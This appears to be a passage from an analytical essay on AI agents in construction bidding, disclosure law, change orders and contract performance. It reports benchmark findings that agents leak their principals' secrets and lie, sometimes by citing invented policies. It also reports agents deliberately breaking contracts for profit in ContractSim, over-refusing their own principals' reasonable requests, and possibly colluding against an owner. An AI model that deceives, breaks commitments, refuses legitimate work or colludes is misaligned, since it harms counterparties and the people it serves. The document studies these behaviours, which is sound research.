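The two bids look equally cheap, but the skewed one earns the contractor $40,000. Each extra dollar on the rock price adds $1,000 to the bid and $2,000 to the expected bill, while each 20 cents off the gravel price takes $1,000 from both. *Optimal Scaling Auctions* (Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, 2024) explains skewing similarly, treating the weights that the owner uses to score bids as prices. When the estimate for an item is too low, raising its unit price adds less to the bid than to the expected bill.

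Skewing is also risky. If the job turns out to need only 500 cubic yards of rock, the skewed bid brings in $105,000 against costs of $125,000.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from outside construction. Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, studied firms that bid a price per unit for each species of tree on a tract. The Forest Service ranked bids using its own volume estimates, but the winner paid for the volume it actually cut. Because these bidders were buying, they gained by bidding high on species that the service had overestimated. Athey and Levin compared bids with the volumes later cut and found that bidders had private information and used it to distort their bids. The distortion affected the government's revenue and sometimes who won, so a tract did not always go to the firm that could make the best use of it.

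*Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (Bolotnyy and Vasserman, 2023) uses data on Massachusetts bridge maintenance, covering 440 projects according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023). The data fit a model in which firms skew their bids but dislike risk, so they put lower unit prices on items whose quantities are uncertain. In the road example, a cautious contractor might charge $65 for rock rather than $90.

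An owner could prevent this skewing by asking for one fixed price, but the contractor would then charge for the risk of finding more rock. This is why the researchers defend unit pricing despite the skew.

### When agents read the drawings

Finding the owner's error used to take an experienced estimator with time to spare. An agent that measures quantities from drawings could check every item in every tender for such errors, and who gains would then depend on which parties have an agent like this.

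If only one bidder has such an agent, that bidder can use part of its advantage to lower its bid and make sure it wins. With rock at $90 and gravel at $8, it bids $130,000 and beats a rival that trusts the estimate and bids $150,000. The owner picks the lower bid and ends up paying $220,000, but would have paid the rival $200,000.

If every bidder's agent finds the error, competition returns the gain to the owner. Bidders can keep cutting the gravel price until it reaches $4. The winning bid is then $110,000, and the final bill is $200,000, which just covers the contractor's costs.

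The owner's best defence is to run the same check before the tender and correct the estimate. It can also test the bids by using software to calculate, for every item, the quantity at which the cheaper bid changes, and having an engineer judge how likely that quantity is. The $130,000 bid, for example, stops being the cheaper of the two once the rock exceeds 1,500 cubic yards. American federal agencies may reject a bid whose unit prices are so unbalanced that it poses an unacceptable risk.

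If uncertainty about quantities limits how much bidders skew their bids, as Bolotnyy and Vasserman's result suggests, an agent that makes a bidder surer of the quantities should lead the bidder to skew more. The agent should also reduce the amount the bidder adds for risk. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Drawings also don't show everything. A firm that dug the foundations next door may know about rock that isn't recorded in any document a rival's agent can read. Old project records could therefore become more valuable as the advantage from reading drawings disappears.

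### What the law requires firms to reveal

A firm bargaining at arm's length generally has no duty to volunteer what it knows. The electrician can keep its costs to itself, and the general contractor needn't mention its contingency. But under American law, a party that signed in justified reliance on a false statement of material fact can usually cancel the contract, and it may be able to claim damages for fraud if the statement was deliberately false.

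The law tolerates some bluffing about limits. For example, the American Bar Association's model ethics rules for lawyers do not ordinarily treat a statement about what price a client would accept as a statement of material fact. Falsely saying "We can't go above $880,000" is therefore fairly safe, but saying "We have a written quote for $870,000" may be fraud if no such quote exists. An agent told to bargain hard could easily go from making the first kind of claim to making the second.

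Half-truths can count as misrepresentation too. If an owner has three soil borings and gives bidders only the two that missed the rock, it has misled them without saying anything false.

The US government has to reveal more than a private owner does. Under the superior knowledge doctrine, a contractor can recover extra costs if the government knew a vital fact, knew the contractor didn't, and failed to disclose it, provided the contractor had no reason to look for it. In *Helene Curtis Industries v. United States* (1963), a company priced an order for disinfectant on the assumption that it would only have to mix the ingredients. The government knew from its own research that one of them needed grinding first.

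Owners can also be responsible for errors in their plans that they don't know about. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor building a dry dock in Brooklyn had to move a sewer and followed the government's drawings, which did not show a dam in a connecting sewer. During a heavy rainstorm at high tide, the dam diverted water into the new section, which burst and flooded the site. The officials in charge had not known about the dam, but the Supreme Court ruled for the contractor because an owner that supplies plans implicitly promises that they are adequate. General clauses telling the contractor to inspect the site do not cancel that promise. Most American states apply the Spearin doctrine in some form. English courts do not generally imply such a promise.

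A differing site conditions clause, standard in American federal construction contracts, covers unexpected ground conditions. The usual version applies to conditions that differ materially from what the contract documents indicate, and to unknown conditions that are unusual for that kind of work. The contractor gives notice before disturbing the ground, and the price and schedule can then be adjusted.

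This clause also reduces the reward for hiding a site report. Suppose bidders estimate a one-in-five chance of hitting rock that would cost $100,000 to remove. Without the clause, each adds at least $20,000 to its price, so an owner that knows the rock is there saves up to $80,000 by hiding the report. With the clause, bidders don't add the $20,000, because the owner pays for the rock if it appears. The owner then gains nothing by hiding the report.

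Agents could weaken some of these protections for contractors, because the law mostly helps a firm that neither knew about the problem nor had reason to know. As with ambiguous and buried clauses, the owner could point to a warning that the contractor's agent logged, or argue that any competent bidder's software would have found the error. It is unclear how far courts will accept the second argument.

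### Default rules that force disclosure

A default rule is what the law applies when a contract doesn't cover a point. The usual advice is to choose the rule that most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), argued that the law should sometimes choose a rule that the better-informed party dislikes. To avoid the rule, that party has to propose a different term, which reveals what it knows.

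Their best-known example is the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A carrier delivered a broken mill shaft late, and the court held that the carrier did not owe the mill's lost profits because it had no reason to foresee them. A customer who could suffer unusually large losses must therefore tell the carrier in advance to recover them, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

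Suppose the warehouse owner would lose $20,000 for each day of delay because a tenant is moving in before Christmas, when most owners would lose $5,000. If the law limits the owner to recovering ordinary losses unless it discloses larger ones, the owner has a reason to mention the tenant, and the general contractor can plan a second shift. But disclosure also shows how much the owner values finishing on time, which the contractor can use to raise its price. Jason Johnston made this objection in 1990, and it means some owners will prefer to keep quiet and go without the protection.

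Agents make it easier to draft exceptions to default rules, which should help these rules force disclosure. But they also make it easy to put the same exception in every contract. If every owner's agent adds a clause requiring payment for "all losses, foreseeable or not", the contractor learns nothing from it about a particular owner. These rules would force more disclosure if an exception had to state the expected loss in dollars.

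### Agents that give secrets away

To bargain well, an agent often needs facts that the other side must not learn. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that many agents reveal these facts in ordinary conversation, even when the other side doesn't use a trick like the one that extracted best and final offers in the MIT competition. All the tests are simulations, and none is set in construction.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports results for 17 open-weight models on SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Depending on the model, agents told the other side their principal's reservation price, the worst price the principal would accept, in 2% to 80% of negotiations. All but one of the models revealed this price more often than they accepted a deal worse than it. One agent seeking a refund on an internet bill wrote that it would take $165 but needed at least $145, and it got $145.

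Liu measured the effect of such a sentence by adding one to the messages of a simple rule-based negotiator. The negotiator's share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. That is close to a worst case, because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly the negotiator's limit once a message revealed it.

Larger commercial models leak less, but they still leak. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues measured leakage by having a second model try to infer the principal's secrets from each reply, giving more weight to the more damaging secrets. Leakage was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for the small Qwen3-4B. Training for loyalty cut leakage in another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 37% to about 6% and slightly improved its task performance. The remaining leaks mostly occurred when an agent supported a legitimate request with a fact nobody had asked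 for. For example, an electrician's agent might ask for faster payment and explain that the bank has cut the firm's credit line.

Telling an agent to keep a secret only partly prevents leaks. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested agents in group negotiations where they had to cooperate while protecting sensitive facts. GPT-5 revealed or hinted at 35% of the sensitive information when it had to judge for itself what was sensitive, and 25% when its instructions listed what to withhold. Listing it lowered the rate from 36% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 56% to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. Newer models have since replaced all three.

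An agent can also be too secretive. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models and found that three rarely leaked but refused many reasonable requests from their own principals. Such an agent might refuse to summarise a general contractor's own notes for the contractor. Li and Shi argue that better secrecy brings more refusals. Li works for a company that sells negotiating agents. Later results from Huang and colleagues on the same test suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. Their training cut a small model's rate of wrongful refusals from 42% to 11%, while its leaks fell slightly, from 12% to 10%.

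Offers can reveal a limit even if the messages sent with them do not. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) lists response times, the size and pattern of concessions, and the number of rounds as possible clues. For example, the general contractor's agent that conceded steadily from $800,000 would next offer $812,000 and $824,000. An electrician's agent that knows the ten-round deadline and guesses the rule can work out the $920,000 limit from those three figures. Varying the concessions at random would make this harder.

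### Agents that mislead

Agents also protect secrets by misleading the other side, as the lie rates in PieArena showed. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over goods such as rice and soap, and sometimes told only one side the other's reservation price. Another model rated the informed agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

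The informed agents did worse than the uninformed ones, which took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, partly because they opened with a demand that the informed agent knew was unrealistic but still moved towards. If this result holds more widely, a leaked limit may cost a firm less today than Liu's experiment implies. Relying on this would be risky, though, because the general contractor could use a simple program to set the offers and never go above an electrician's known limit.

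Training a model to earn more can make it less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model purely for profit as a buyer or seller, it got better prices and its honesty scores fell. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. A construction software vendor that trains its agents to save money could unintentionally produce the same behaviour.

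The closest test to a general contractor rejecting a valid claim comes from customer service. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the researchers checked that an agent knew what a customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to refuse without telling it to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of these cases. Outside debt collection, at least 82% of lies involved an invented policy. An electrician whose claim is firmly refused should therefore ask for the clause number and read the clause.

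The same researchers found that trust made lies more effective. Lies from the models that lied often worked about 18% of the time on simulated customers who started out suspicious and 58% of the time on those who started out trusting. That could matter for an electrician who has worked with the same general contractor for years and rarely checks its answers.

Simulated bidders in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived even more often, at a rate above 84%, without any instruction to do so. Explicit permission to deceive led GPT-5 to put more deception into its bids but did not help it win. The rates in these experiments differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things as deception, from sales talk to falsely denying a known debt.

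### Shared platforms and the fight over their data

Hiding information causes trouble, but sharing everything, which a common project platform would make easy, could also leave firms worse off. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten recent models in simulated trades. In an auction with several buyers and sellers, agents that knew only who ranked above whom captured most of the available gains. When they also knew everyone's exact values and costs, sellers demanded more and, with most models, buyers offered less. The share of gains captured fell from 95% to 64% with Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% with Grok 4.7.

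Results for swaps of goods were more encouraging. With two types of goods, exact figures helped some models and hurt others. With ten types, they helped nine of the ten models, because the agents had many more possible trades to search. An electrical subcontract with dozens of terms may be closer to the ten-type case. But for a single price, these results give firms little reason to reveal their limits. They can still share facts about the job, such as corrected quantities and site reports.

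Many of those facts are already stored on shared platforms. Procore's, for example, can hold drawings, questions to the designer, site records and payment applications from firms that may later be in dispute with each other. The firm that runs the project's account usually decides what the others can see, so a general contractor's agent may search the whole job while the electrician's sees only a small part of it. These settings can also keep a secret, such as the contingency, from an agent altogether. In May 2026, Datagrid (2026), an AI company that Procore owns, announced more precise controls over what AI can access.

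Software companies are now fighting over who may use this data. In September 2025, Procore cut off access for Trunk Tools, whose agents answer questions about project documents, as the trade magazine ENR reported in *Trunk Tools Removed From Procore API Access, Groundbreak Attendance Refunded*. Procore's new terms barred companies in its marketplace from downloading data in bulk for commercial purposes, including training language models. Procore said it was protecting customers' data. Trunk Tools replied that the data belonged to the customers, and its chief executive said that, as far as the company knew, every other startup that applied to the marketplace had been accepted.

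Procore also had a commercial interest. That October it presented its own tool for building agents, then bought Datagrid, and in May 2026 launched a set of agents inside its platform, according to CIMdata's *New Procore AI Experience Embeds Datagrid into Procore* (2026). Procore still allows outsiders some access. Its *Building the Foundation for AI in Construction* announces new connections that let other companies' agents search project files and act on them, within a marketplace that Procore manages. In June 2026, an opinion piece in ENR, *Construction Platforms Are Already Fighting Over Data to Train AI Agents*, warned that platforms were hoarding data and undoing earlier progress towards open standards.

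Lawyers who spoke to ENR doubted that a platform could own a document just because someone had uploaded it. They thought ownership was a question for contractors, designers and their clients, and could be hard to settle for work that a contractor produces for a client. Owning files is also of limited use to a firm that can't access them. An electrical subcontractor that relies on the general contractor's account could lose access during a dispute, so it should keep its own copies and ask for a subcontract term that lets it export its records and use an agent of its choice on them.

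## Change orders and whether agents keep their contracts

Project records matter most when the work changes. Suppose the owner's tenant decides, four months into the warehouse job, to pack goods in an area marked as storage on the drawings. Packing needs brighter light than storage, so the electrician has to supply fixtures and circuits that nobody priced.

A contract could cover this, but it would also have to cover everything else a tenant might want, every kind of ground that might lie under the building and every product a manufacturer might stop making. Writing all that down would cost far more than dealing with the changes that actually come up, so the parties sign an incomplete contract and include a procedure for changing it.

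*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) cites the Boston road project known as the Big Dig as an extreme example. It had 12,000 changes to more than 150 design and construction contracts, which led to $1.6bn in cost overruns. Incomplete designs accounted for $737m of this, and site conditions that differed from the designs for another $357m. Even a simple paving job seldom uses exactly the estimated amount of asphalt. California's transport department, Caltrans, pays the contractor's unit price when the difference is small, but the two sides renegotiate if the quantity of an item differs from the estimate by 25% or more.

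### Fixed prices, cost-plus and changes

An owner can pay for more detailed drawings to reduce the number of changes, or choose a pricing rule that makes each change easier. Bajari and Tadelis (2001) modeled this choice in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, based on facts about private-sector construction.

A fixed price gives the contractor a good reason to control costs, but each change starts a new negotiation. Cost-plus makes changes easier but gives the contractor little reason to save. Bajari and Tadelis's model favours cost-plus for more complex projects. (Contracts that share savings and overruns fall between the two.)

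Suppose the electrician would save $24,000 more under a fixed price than under cost-plus, but each change on a fixed-price job costs the two firms $3,000 in arguments. The fixed price is then cheaper overall only if the job has fewer than eight changes. If agents cut the cost of each argument to $1,000, the fixed price is cheaper for any job with fewer than 24 changes. Agents could therefore make fixed prices practical for more complicated buildings. If they prolong the arguments instead, they will have the opposite effect.

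### Hold-up after the award

Several electricians compete for the work before the award, but afterwards the general contractor depends on the one it chose, and that electrician can charge more for changes. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose the extra lighting would cost any electrician $40,000, and bringing in a second firm to do it would cost the general contractor another $25,000 in delay and coordination. The first electrician can then ask for almost $65,000.

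The general contractor can do the same thing to the electrician. If the electrician installs the lights before the two agree on a price, it can't take its labour back, and the general contractor may offer $30,000 for work that cost $40,000.

Standard terms limit hold-up. Under AIA's *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017), the owner and architect can issue a construction change directive to order work without the general contractor's agreement, and the work goes ahead while the parties settle the price. Contracts can also fix labour rates and mark-ups for extra work in advance. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a price rise that one firm obtained by threatening to stop work when the other had no realistic alternative.

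An agent could make hold-up more effective by reading the schedule, working out which week a delay would hurt the other firm most, and raising its principal's price then. Experienced site managers can already tell when the other side is desperate, but they rarely have time to check for every small change.

### What changes cost beyond the extra work

Changes are expensive even if nobody exploits them. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis distinguish the direct cost of extra work from adaptation costs, which come from disrupted crews, rescheduled suppliers, haggling and disputes. They estimated adaptation costs from bids for Caltrans highway contracts. A bidder that expects a change to bring in a dollar of profit should lower its bid by a dollar to win the job. But in the 2007 data, bids rose by about $2 for every dollar that certain changes later brought in, which suggests that contractors expected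 those changes to cost them more than the added revenue.

Another explanation is that jobs with many changes are simply harder. To test this, the economists controlled for Caltrans's own cost estimates, the identity of the bidder and its distance from the site. Individual Caltrans engineers also have discretion over payments for changes, so payments vary with the engineer as well as the work, and the economists used this variation in their test. The estimated costs were still large.

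In the published version of *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) put adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14% of the winning bid and found much smaller mark-ups from private information and market power. On an $890,000 electrical subcontract, adaptation costs in that range would be about $67,000 to $125,000, more than the $60,000 of surplus the two firms have to bargain over.

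The percentages come from paving public roads and may not apply to private work such as wiring a warehouse. Still, a firm could plausibly gain more from an agent that makes changes go smoothly than from one that wins a few thousand dollars on the original price. That depends on how much of the cost comes from haggling, which an agent can shorten, rather than from disruption, such as a crew having to stop one task and start another, which an agent can do little about. The headline estimate doesn't separate the two.

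### One change, from drawing to payment

Verrastro and Baum, two architects writing for the AIA, call change orders the primary way to modify a construction contract. Under the AIA's forms, the change to brighter lighting would go through six steps: event, notice, entitlement, pricing, approval and payment.

The electrician may see a revised drawing several days after the general contractor does, because the general conditions from AIA (2017) route the architect's communications with subcontractors through the general contractor.

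The electrician then has to give notice. Under the clause quoted in My Construction Expert's *A Word to the Wise*, the general contractor has 21 days to give notice, counted from the event or from when it first recognised the condition behind the claim, whichever is later. If the subcontract also allows 21 days and the electrician reports on day 20, the general contractor has one day left to write to the owner. If the general contractor had kept the drawing for two days before passing it on, its own deadline might already have passed.

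The AIA's subcontract form avoids this problem. PHCPPros' *Please Take Notice* explains that a claim must reach the general contractor at least two working days before its own deadline for passing the claim on, so a report on day 20 would be late. The deadline is even shorter for unexpected site conditions, which the general contractor must report within 14 days and before disturbing them (CCD Magazine, 2019).

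A firm that misses a notice deadline can lose its whole claim. Foley & Lardner's *The Importance of Knowing and Complying With Your Contract's Notice Provisions* names six states, including New York and Florida, whose courts have at times barred all recovery because a contractor did not follow a notice clause exactly. In a Massachusetts case, Endicott Constructors lost a claim for extra time because it couldn't prove it had given notice within seven days. AIA Contract Documents' *Notice of Claims* warns that contractors who give notice late lose any chance of compensation, with few exceptions. Some courts are more forgiving, especially if the other party already knew about the problem.

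Tracking these deadlines is probably one of the safest jobs to give an agent, since an unnecessary notice does little harm and a missed one could cost the electrician $44,000. But an agent's alert can also start the notice period. If the general contractor's agent flags the new lighting as soon as the drawing arrives, the owner may argue that the general contractor recognised the change that day, even if nobody read the alert for two weeks.

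Entitlement means the right to extra money or time. The electrician will point out that the original drawing was marked "storage". The general contractor may reply that the specification already required lighting "suitable for the tenant's operations", while telling the owner that the change is clearly extra. The AIA (2017) standard subcontract makes it harder to take both positions. If the general contractor brings a claim against the owner that relates to the electrician's work, it must promptly give the electrician all information about that part of the claim. So if the general contractor's agent writes to the owner about how strong the lighting claim is, the letter would help the electrician too.

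If the change is extra, the parties price it. The work costs the electrician $40,000. The electrician adds 10% and the general contractor adds 5%:

$40,000 × 1.10 = $44,000

$44,000 × 1.05 = $46,200

The general contractor earns $2,200 if the owner pays in full. It earns a little more if the electrician's price is higher, so its agent has little reason to challenge an inflated price until the owner objects. If the electrician overstates its cost by $5,000, the owner's bill rises by $5,775.

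The owner, general contractor and architect all have to agree to the change order. The electrician's price goes into a separate change to its subcontract. If the general contractor signs that change for $44,000 and the owner later accepts only $40,000, the general contractor loses $4,000. If it waits for the owner to agree first, the electrician may install the old lights in the meantime and have to take them down again. Firms also need to decide whether an agent has authority to approve a change.

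Payment usually comes with the monthly bills, less retention. If retention is 10% under both contracts, the electrician receives $39,600 of its $44,000 for now, slightly less than its cost. If the general contractor fails to pay through no fault of the electrician, the AIA's subcontract lets the electrician give notice once a payment is seven days late, stop work seven days after that, and add its reasonable costs of stopping and restarting to the price.

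### An agent that builds the file

Procore's subsidiary Datagrid sells a Change Order Agent for the middle of this process. Datagrid's *Change Order Negotiation* (2026) describes how the agent prepares a general contractor to negotiate. The agent reads the contract and subcontracts and pulls out the clauses on scope, notice and changes. It then puts the architect's instructions, the formal questions to the designer and the drawing revisions in date order to show how an instruction led to extra work.

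The agent also checks each line of the price against labour records, invoices and equipment logs, and flags unsupported lines. It then assembles everything into a package and lists the missing records. It can draw on Procore, Autodesk's construction software, the Primavera scheduling program, and the firm's email and document storage. People still decide whether to contest a change, choose the negotiating strategy and approve the price.

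That division leaves the most consequential choices to people, but the evidence the agent selects will influence those choices. A manager who receives a tidy package on the packing-area lights may not look for the email in which the electrician agreed to include them. The list of missing records is useful if it reminds a foreman to write down this week's hours, but filling older gaps needs care. Datagrid stresses that records from the time of the change count for more than later reconstructions. A diary entry written in June about work in March carries less weight, and passing it off as a March record would be dishonest.

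The product is for general contractors, who could use it to challenge a subcontractor's price as well as to recover money from owners. An electrician without a similar tool would have only emails and memory to counter the contractor's well-organised file.

### Whether cheaper claims mean more claims

Suppose a claim takes $2,000 of the electrician's staff time to prepare and has an even chance of success. Claims below $4,000 then aren't worth making. If an agent cuts the preparation cost to $100, any claim above $200 is worth making with the same odds. The electrician could also send notices for every drawing revision, just in case, and leave the general contractor to find the few that matter.

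Other effects work against this. An electrician who files a claim for every $300 item may not get another job from the same general contractor. The general contractor's agent can reject weak claims as easily as the electrician's agent writes them. Good records on both sides also leave less to argue about, so some large disputes may shrink. More claims wouldn't necessarily raise contractors' profits, because bidders who expect to profit from claims have a reason to bid lower.

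No published data seem to show which effect is larger. Datagrid gives no figures for the number, size or success of its customers' claims. A useful test would compare change requests per million dollars of work on similar projects before and after firms adopt an agent. Procore probably has the records to do this, but it would have little reason to publish the result if it showed that its product causes more disputes.

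### ContractSim: agreeing a contract and then carrying it out

There is more evidence on what agents do after signing, though it comes from a simulation outside construction. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, in which one agent represents a customer and the other a caterer. The agents first negotiate a contract for pizza, pasta and soup, using ordinary language over at most 50 rounds. They must agree on prices, six payments and the quantities for each of five production weeks.

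In the second stage, the contract runs for 11 weeks, alternating between payments and production. The customer decides how much to pay, and the caterer decides how many ingredients to buy and how many dishes to make. In the most uncertain versions, ingredient prices change at random, up to half an order may go missing, and stored food may spoil. Only the caterer sees these problems. The agents can't talk or renegotiate after signing, and there are no refunds.

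Sajja and colleagues define compliance to allow for bad luck, since even a careful caterer can lose a delivery of tomatoes. They call a party's plan for every situation a policy. The two parties' policies comply with a contract if following both gives at least a 95% probability of satisfying its terms. A rational party that intends to keep its promises chooses the most profitable policy that meets this standard.

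Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, all of which already have successors. Each model played both roles with every model, including itself, in six versions of the game. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations.

Many of these agreements were poor. In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, the contracts benefited both sides on average for all nine pairings of models. In the two highly uncertain versions, they did so for seven pairings in one and only three in the other, where the customer valued the food less and the caterer had less cash. Across all versions, 77% of contracts met the 95% standard. The caterers' agents also made basic mistakes. Between 11% and 31% of their proposals left something out, contained inconsistent figures or exceeded the customer's budget.

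A simple program using the kind of concession rule that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described did better than the models, and the gap grew with uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many settings and kept the best results, while each pair of models had three attempts per version. Still, the program's results show that good contracts were possible in conditions where the models often failed to reach them.

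The results were poor partly because agents rarely added contingency clauses, which set out what happens if something goes wrong. For example, a clause might require the caterer to make up a missing pizza the following week, or let the customer deduct its price. The best contracts with such clauses were worth more to the parties than the best contracts without them. Agents added the clauses when the instructions suggested it, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

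An agent drafting the electrical subcontract could start from the AIA's form, which already includes terms for changes, late payment and defective work. The results suggest that letting an agent replace such a form with its own draft would be risky. They also suggest that a general instruction to "add contingencies" isn't enough, and that someone has to work out which problems are likely and test the clauses against them.

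### Breaking contracts for profit

Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents keep contracts, separately from how they negotiate them, by giving them 180 ready-made contracts and pairing them with simple programs. One program kept its side of the contract until the other party broke it, then stopped performing. The table shows how often agents broke the contract first when paired with this cooperative program, and how many of those breaches seemed deliberate.

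| Agent | Broke contract as customer | Deliberate, as customer | Broke contract as supplier | Deliberate, as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Cooperative program | 0% | none | 3% | not classified |

The rates of first breach therefore ranged from 16% to 90%. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate, but as a customer it complied on 83% of its turns, about what an agent would score by making five of six payments. It typically received all the food and then withheld the last payment. By doing this, it gained an average of $166 over having no contract, compared with about $144 for the cooperative program in the same role.

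Claude Opus 5 often broke contracts as a supplier. Sajja and colleagues describe one case in which it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke fewer contracts in this role, and most of its breaches came from poor planning. Gemini also earned less than the cooperative program.

Another Claude model sorted the breaches by reading the agents' reasoning, in an analysis that Sajja and colleagues call preliminary. The analysis left out 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because they had no usable reasoning. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on this analysis. Agents broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to satisfy as when they were hard, so bad luck is not the main explanation.

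The agents were much better at protecting themselves. When the other side never paid or delivered anything, they stopped cooperating in at least 89% of the relevant games. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop and lost about $20 on average.

The instructions partly explain the breaches. Under them, each agent's priority was to maximise its own profit or value, it could pay $0, and no refunds existed. Few firms would give these instructions to an agent that pays subcontractors, but telling it only to "minimise payments" would be fairly similar.

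Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence to the agents' instructions. They told some agents to avoid breaking the contract unless the other party had done so, and told others that a breach might lose them future contracts with the same party. The rate of first breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Advice to plan ahead and consider several outcomes had no significant effect.

The agents earned less as a result. With both sentences, customers' results fell towards those of the cooperative program, as expected if they had been profiting from breaches. Suppliers' results ended up well below the program's, perhaps because they bought too many ingredients as a precaution. An electrician's agent might similarly keep every promise by ordering far more cable than the job needs.

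The game's setting also seemed to affect how often models breached. Sajja and colleagues rewrote one version of the game as hotel cleaning, with sums 100 times larger, and as computer services for an AI startup, with sums 1,000 times larger, but kept the economics the same. Averaged over both roles and all partners, Claude Opus 5's rate of first breach was 32% in catering, 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in computer services. The larger sums may have caused the increase, or the models may associate different behaviour with each industry. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate changed much less. A construction version could produce different rates.

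ContractSim also leaves out change orders, since the parties cannot renegotiate. It shows whether agents keep their promises, but not whether they would use a half-finished building to force a better price.

### What courts, retained money and reputation would change

On a real job, a firm that breaks a contract may have to pay for the damage. Suppose the electrical work is finished and the general contractor refuses to release the 10% it has held back, or $89,000. The electrician has an 80% chance of winning in court, and each side would spend $40,000 on legal fees that it couldn't recover. The electrician can expect to end up with:

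0.8 × $89,000 − $40,000 = $31,200

Without a settlement, the general contractor can expect to pay $111,200, including its own fees, so both sides would prefer to settle. But the settlement could be anywhere between what the electrician expects to keep after its costs and $111,200, and an electrician that needs cash may accept $50,000. If agents cut each side's costs to $5,000, the range would narrow to $66,200–$76,200. Lower costs would make withholding money less profitable, even if they also led to more claims.

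Retention deals with the opposite problem, a supplier that stops when the remaining payments no longer cover its costs. Suppose the electrician has billed $828,000 and has $62,000 of the price still to earn, but finishing will cost $80,000. Without retention, it would save $18,000 by walking away, before any damages it owed. With 10% of its earlier bills held back, finishing brings in another $82,800, so it does better by completing the work.

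That same money gives the general contractor more to withhold at the end. The electrician's right to stop work is useful in month four, when the general contractor still needs the electrician, but gives little leverage once the electrical work is finished. GPT-5.6-Sol exploited the same weakness by habitually skipping the final payment. One solution is for a third party to hold the retained money, so that neither firm can simply keep it.

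Some researchers are exploring contracts that software carries out automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests whether agents cooperate better when they negotiate their own contracts, ranging from ordinary language to formal terms. The agents performed poorly in its bargaining task when their positions were unequal, as they often are for a general contractor and an electrician. Automatic payment could prevent an agent from withholding money that is clearly due, but someone still has to confirm that the electrician installed the lights and that they work.

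Reputation can protect payments that are too small to sue over. Suppose the general contractor could refuse to pay the $44,000 for the extra lighting and get away with it, but would lose the electrician's goodwill, which saves it $10,000 a year. If it values each year's saving at 90% of the previous year's, starting with next year, the relationship is worth:

$10,000 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $90,000

It should therefore pay. At 80% the relationship is worth only $40,000, and refusing becomes slightly more profitable. A general contractor with many equally good electricians to choose from loses even less by refusing, unless the other electricians hear about it.

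In ContractSim, the sentence about future contracts worked even though no future contracts existed. A general contractor could add the same sentence to its agent's instructions at no cost, even if it didn't plan to hire the electrician again. It may prefer not to, since the agents that broke contracts often earned more. The electrician can't see those instructions, but it can ask other subcontractors whether the general contractor paid them in full at the end of the job.

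## Collusion between agents

Agents can do harm by colluding, which means coordinating at a third party's expense when they should act independently. On a building job, collusion can take two forms. Rival bidders can agree in advance who will win a tender and at what price, which is called bid rigging. A general contractor and a subcontractor, who normally keep each other's prices in check because their interests are opposed, can also work together to inflate the price of a change to the work and bill the owner for it.

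The main experiments on collusion between AI agents concern rival sellers, and a few simulate construction tenders. None includes a contractor's agent and a subcontractor's agent working together against an owner, so the risk of inflated change orders has to be judged from the firms' incentives.

### Inflated changes

If an electrician overstated its cost for the extra lighting in the warehouse's packing area by $5,000, the owner's bill would rise by $5,775. The electrician would get $5,500 of that and the general contractor $275. The general contractor therefore has little to gain from actively helping, unless the electrician shares the money, perhaps through a low price on the next job.

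Two agents might also slide into a milder form of collusion without agreeing to it. If the general contractor judges its agent by profit margin and the electrician judges its own by money recovered, neither agent loses anything when the owner overpays. Each inflated claim that succeeds also gives the electrician's agent a reason to inflate another.

The general contractor's incentive changes if it might have to pay for the work itself, for instance because the owner can refuse the change. It is probably most tempted to collude under a cost-plus prime contract with a percentage fee. An owner can protect itself by having its own agent price the change from the drawings before that agent sees the contractor's figure.

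On public jobs, the official who approves changes may also be involved. The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) treats this as corruption, which links a bidder to an official, and uses "collusion" only for coordination among bidders. It warns that weak controls after a contract is awarded can allow unjustified changes and cost overruns. Frequent changes are a common warning sign, but honestly run projects often have them too.

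### How firms rig bids

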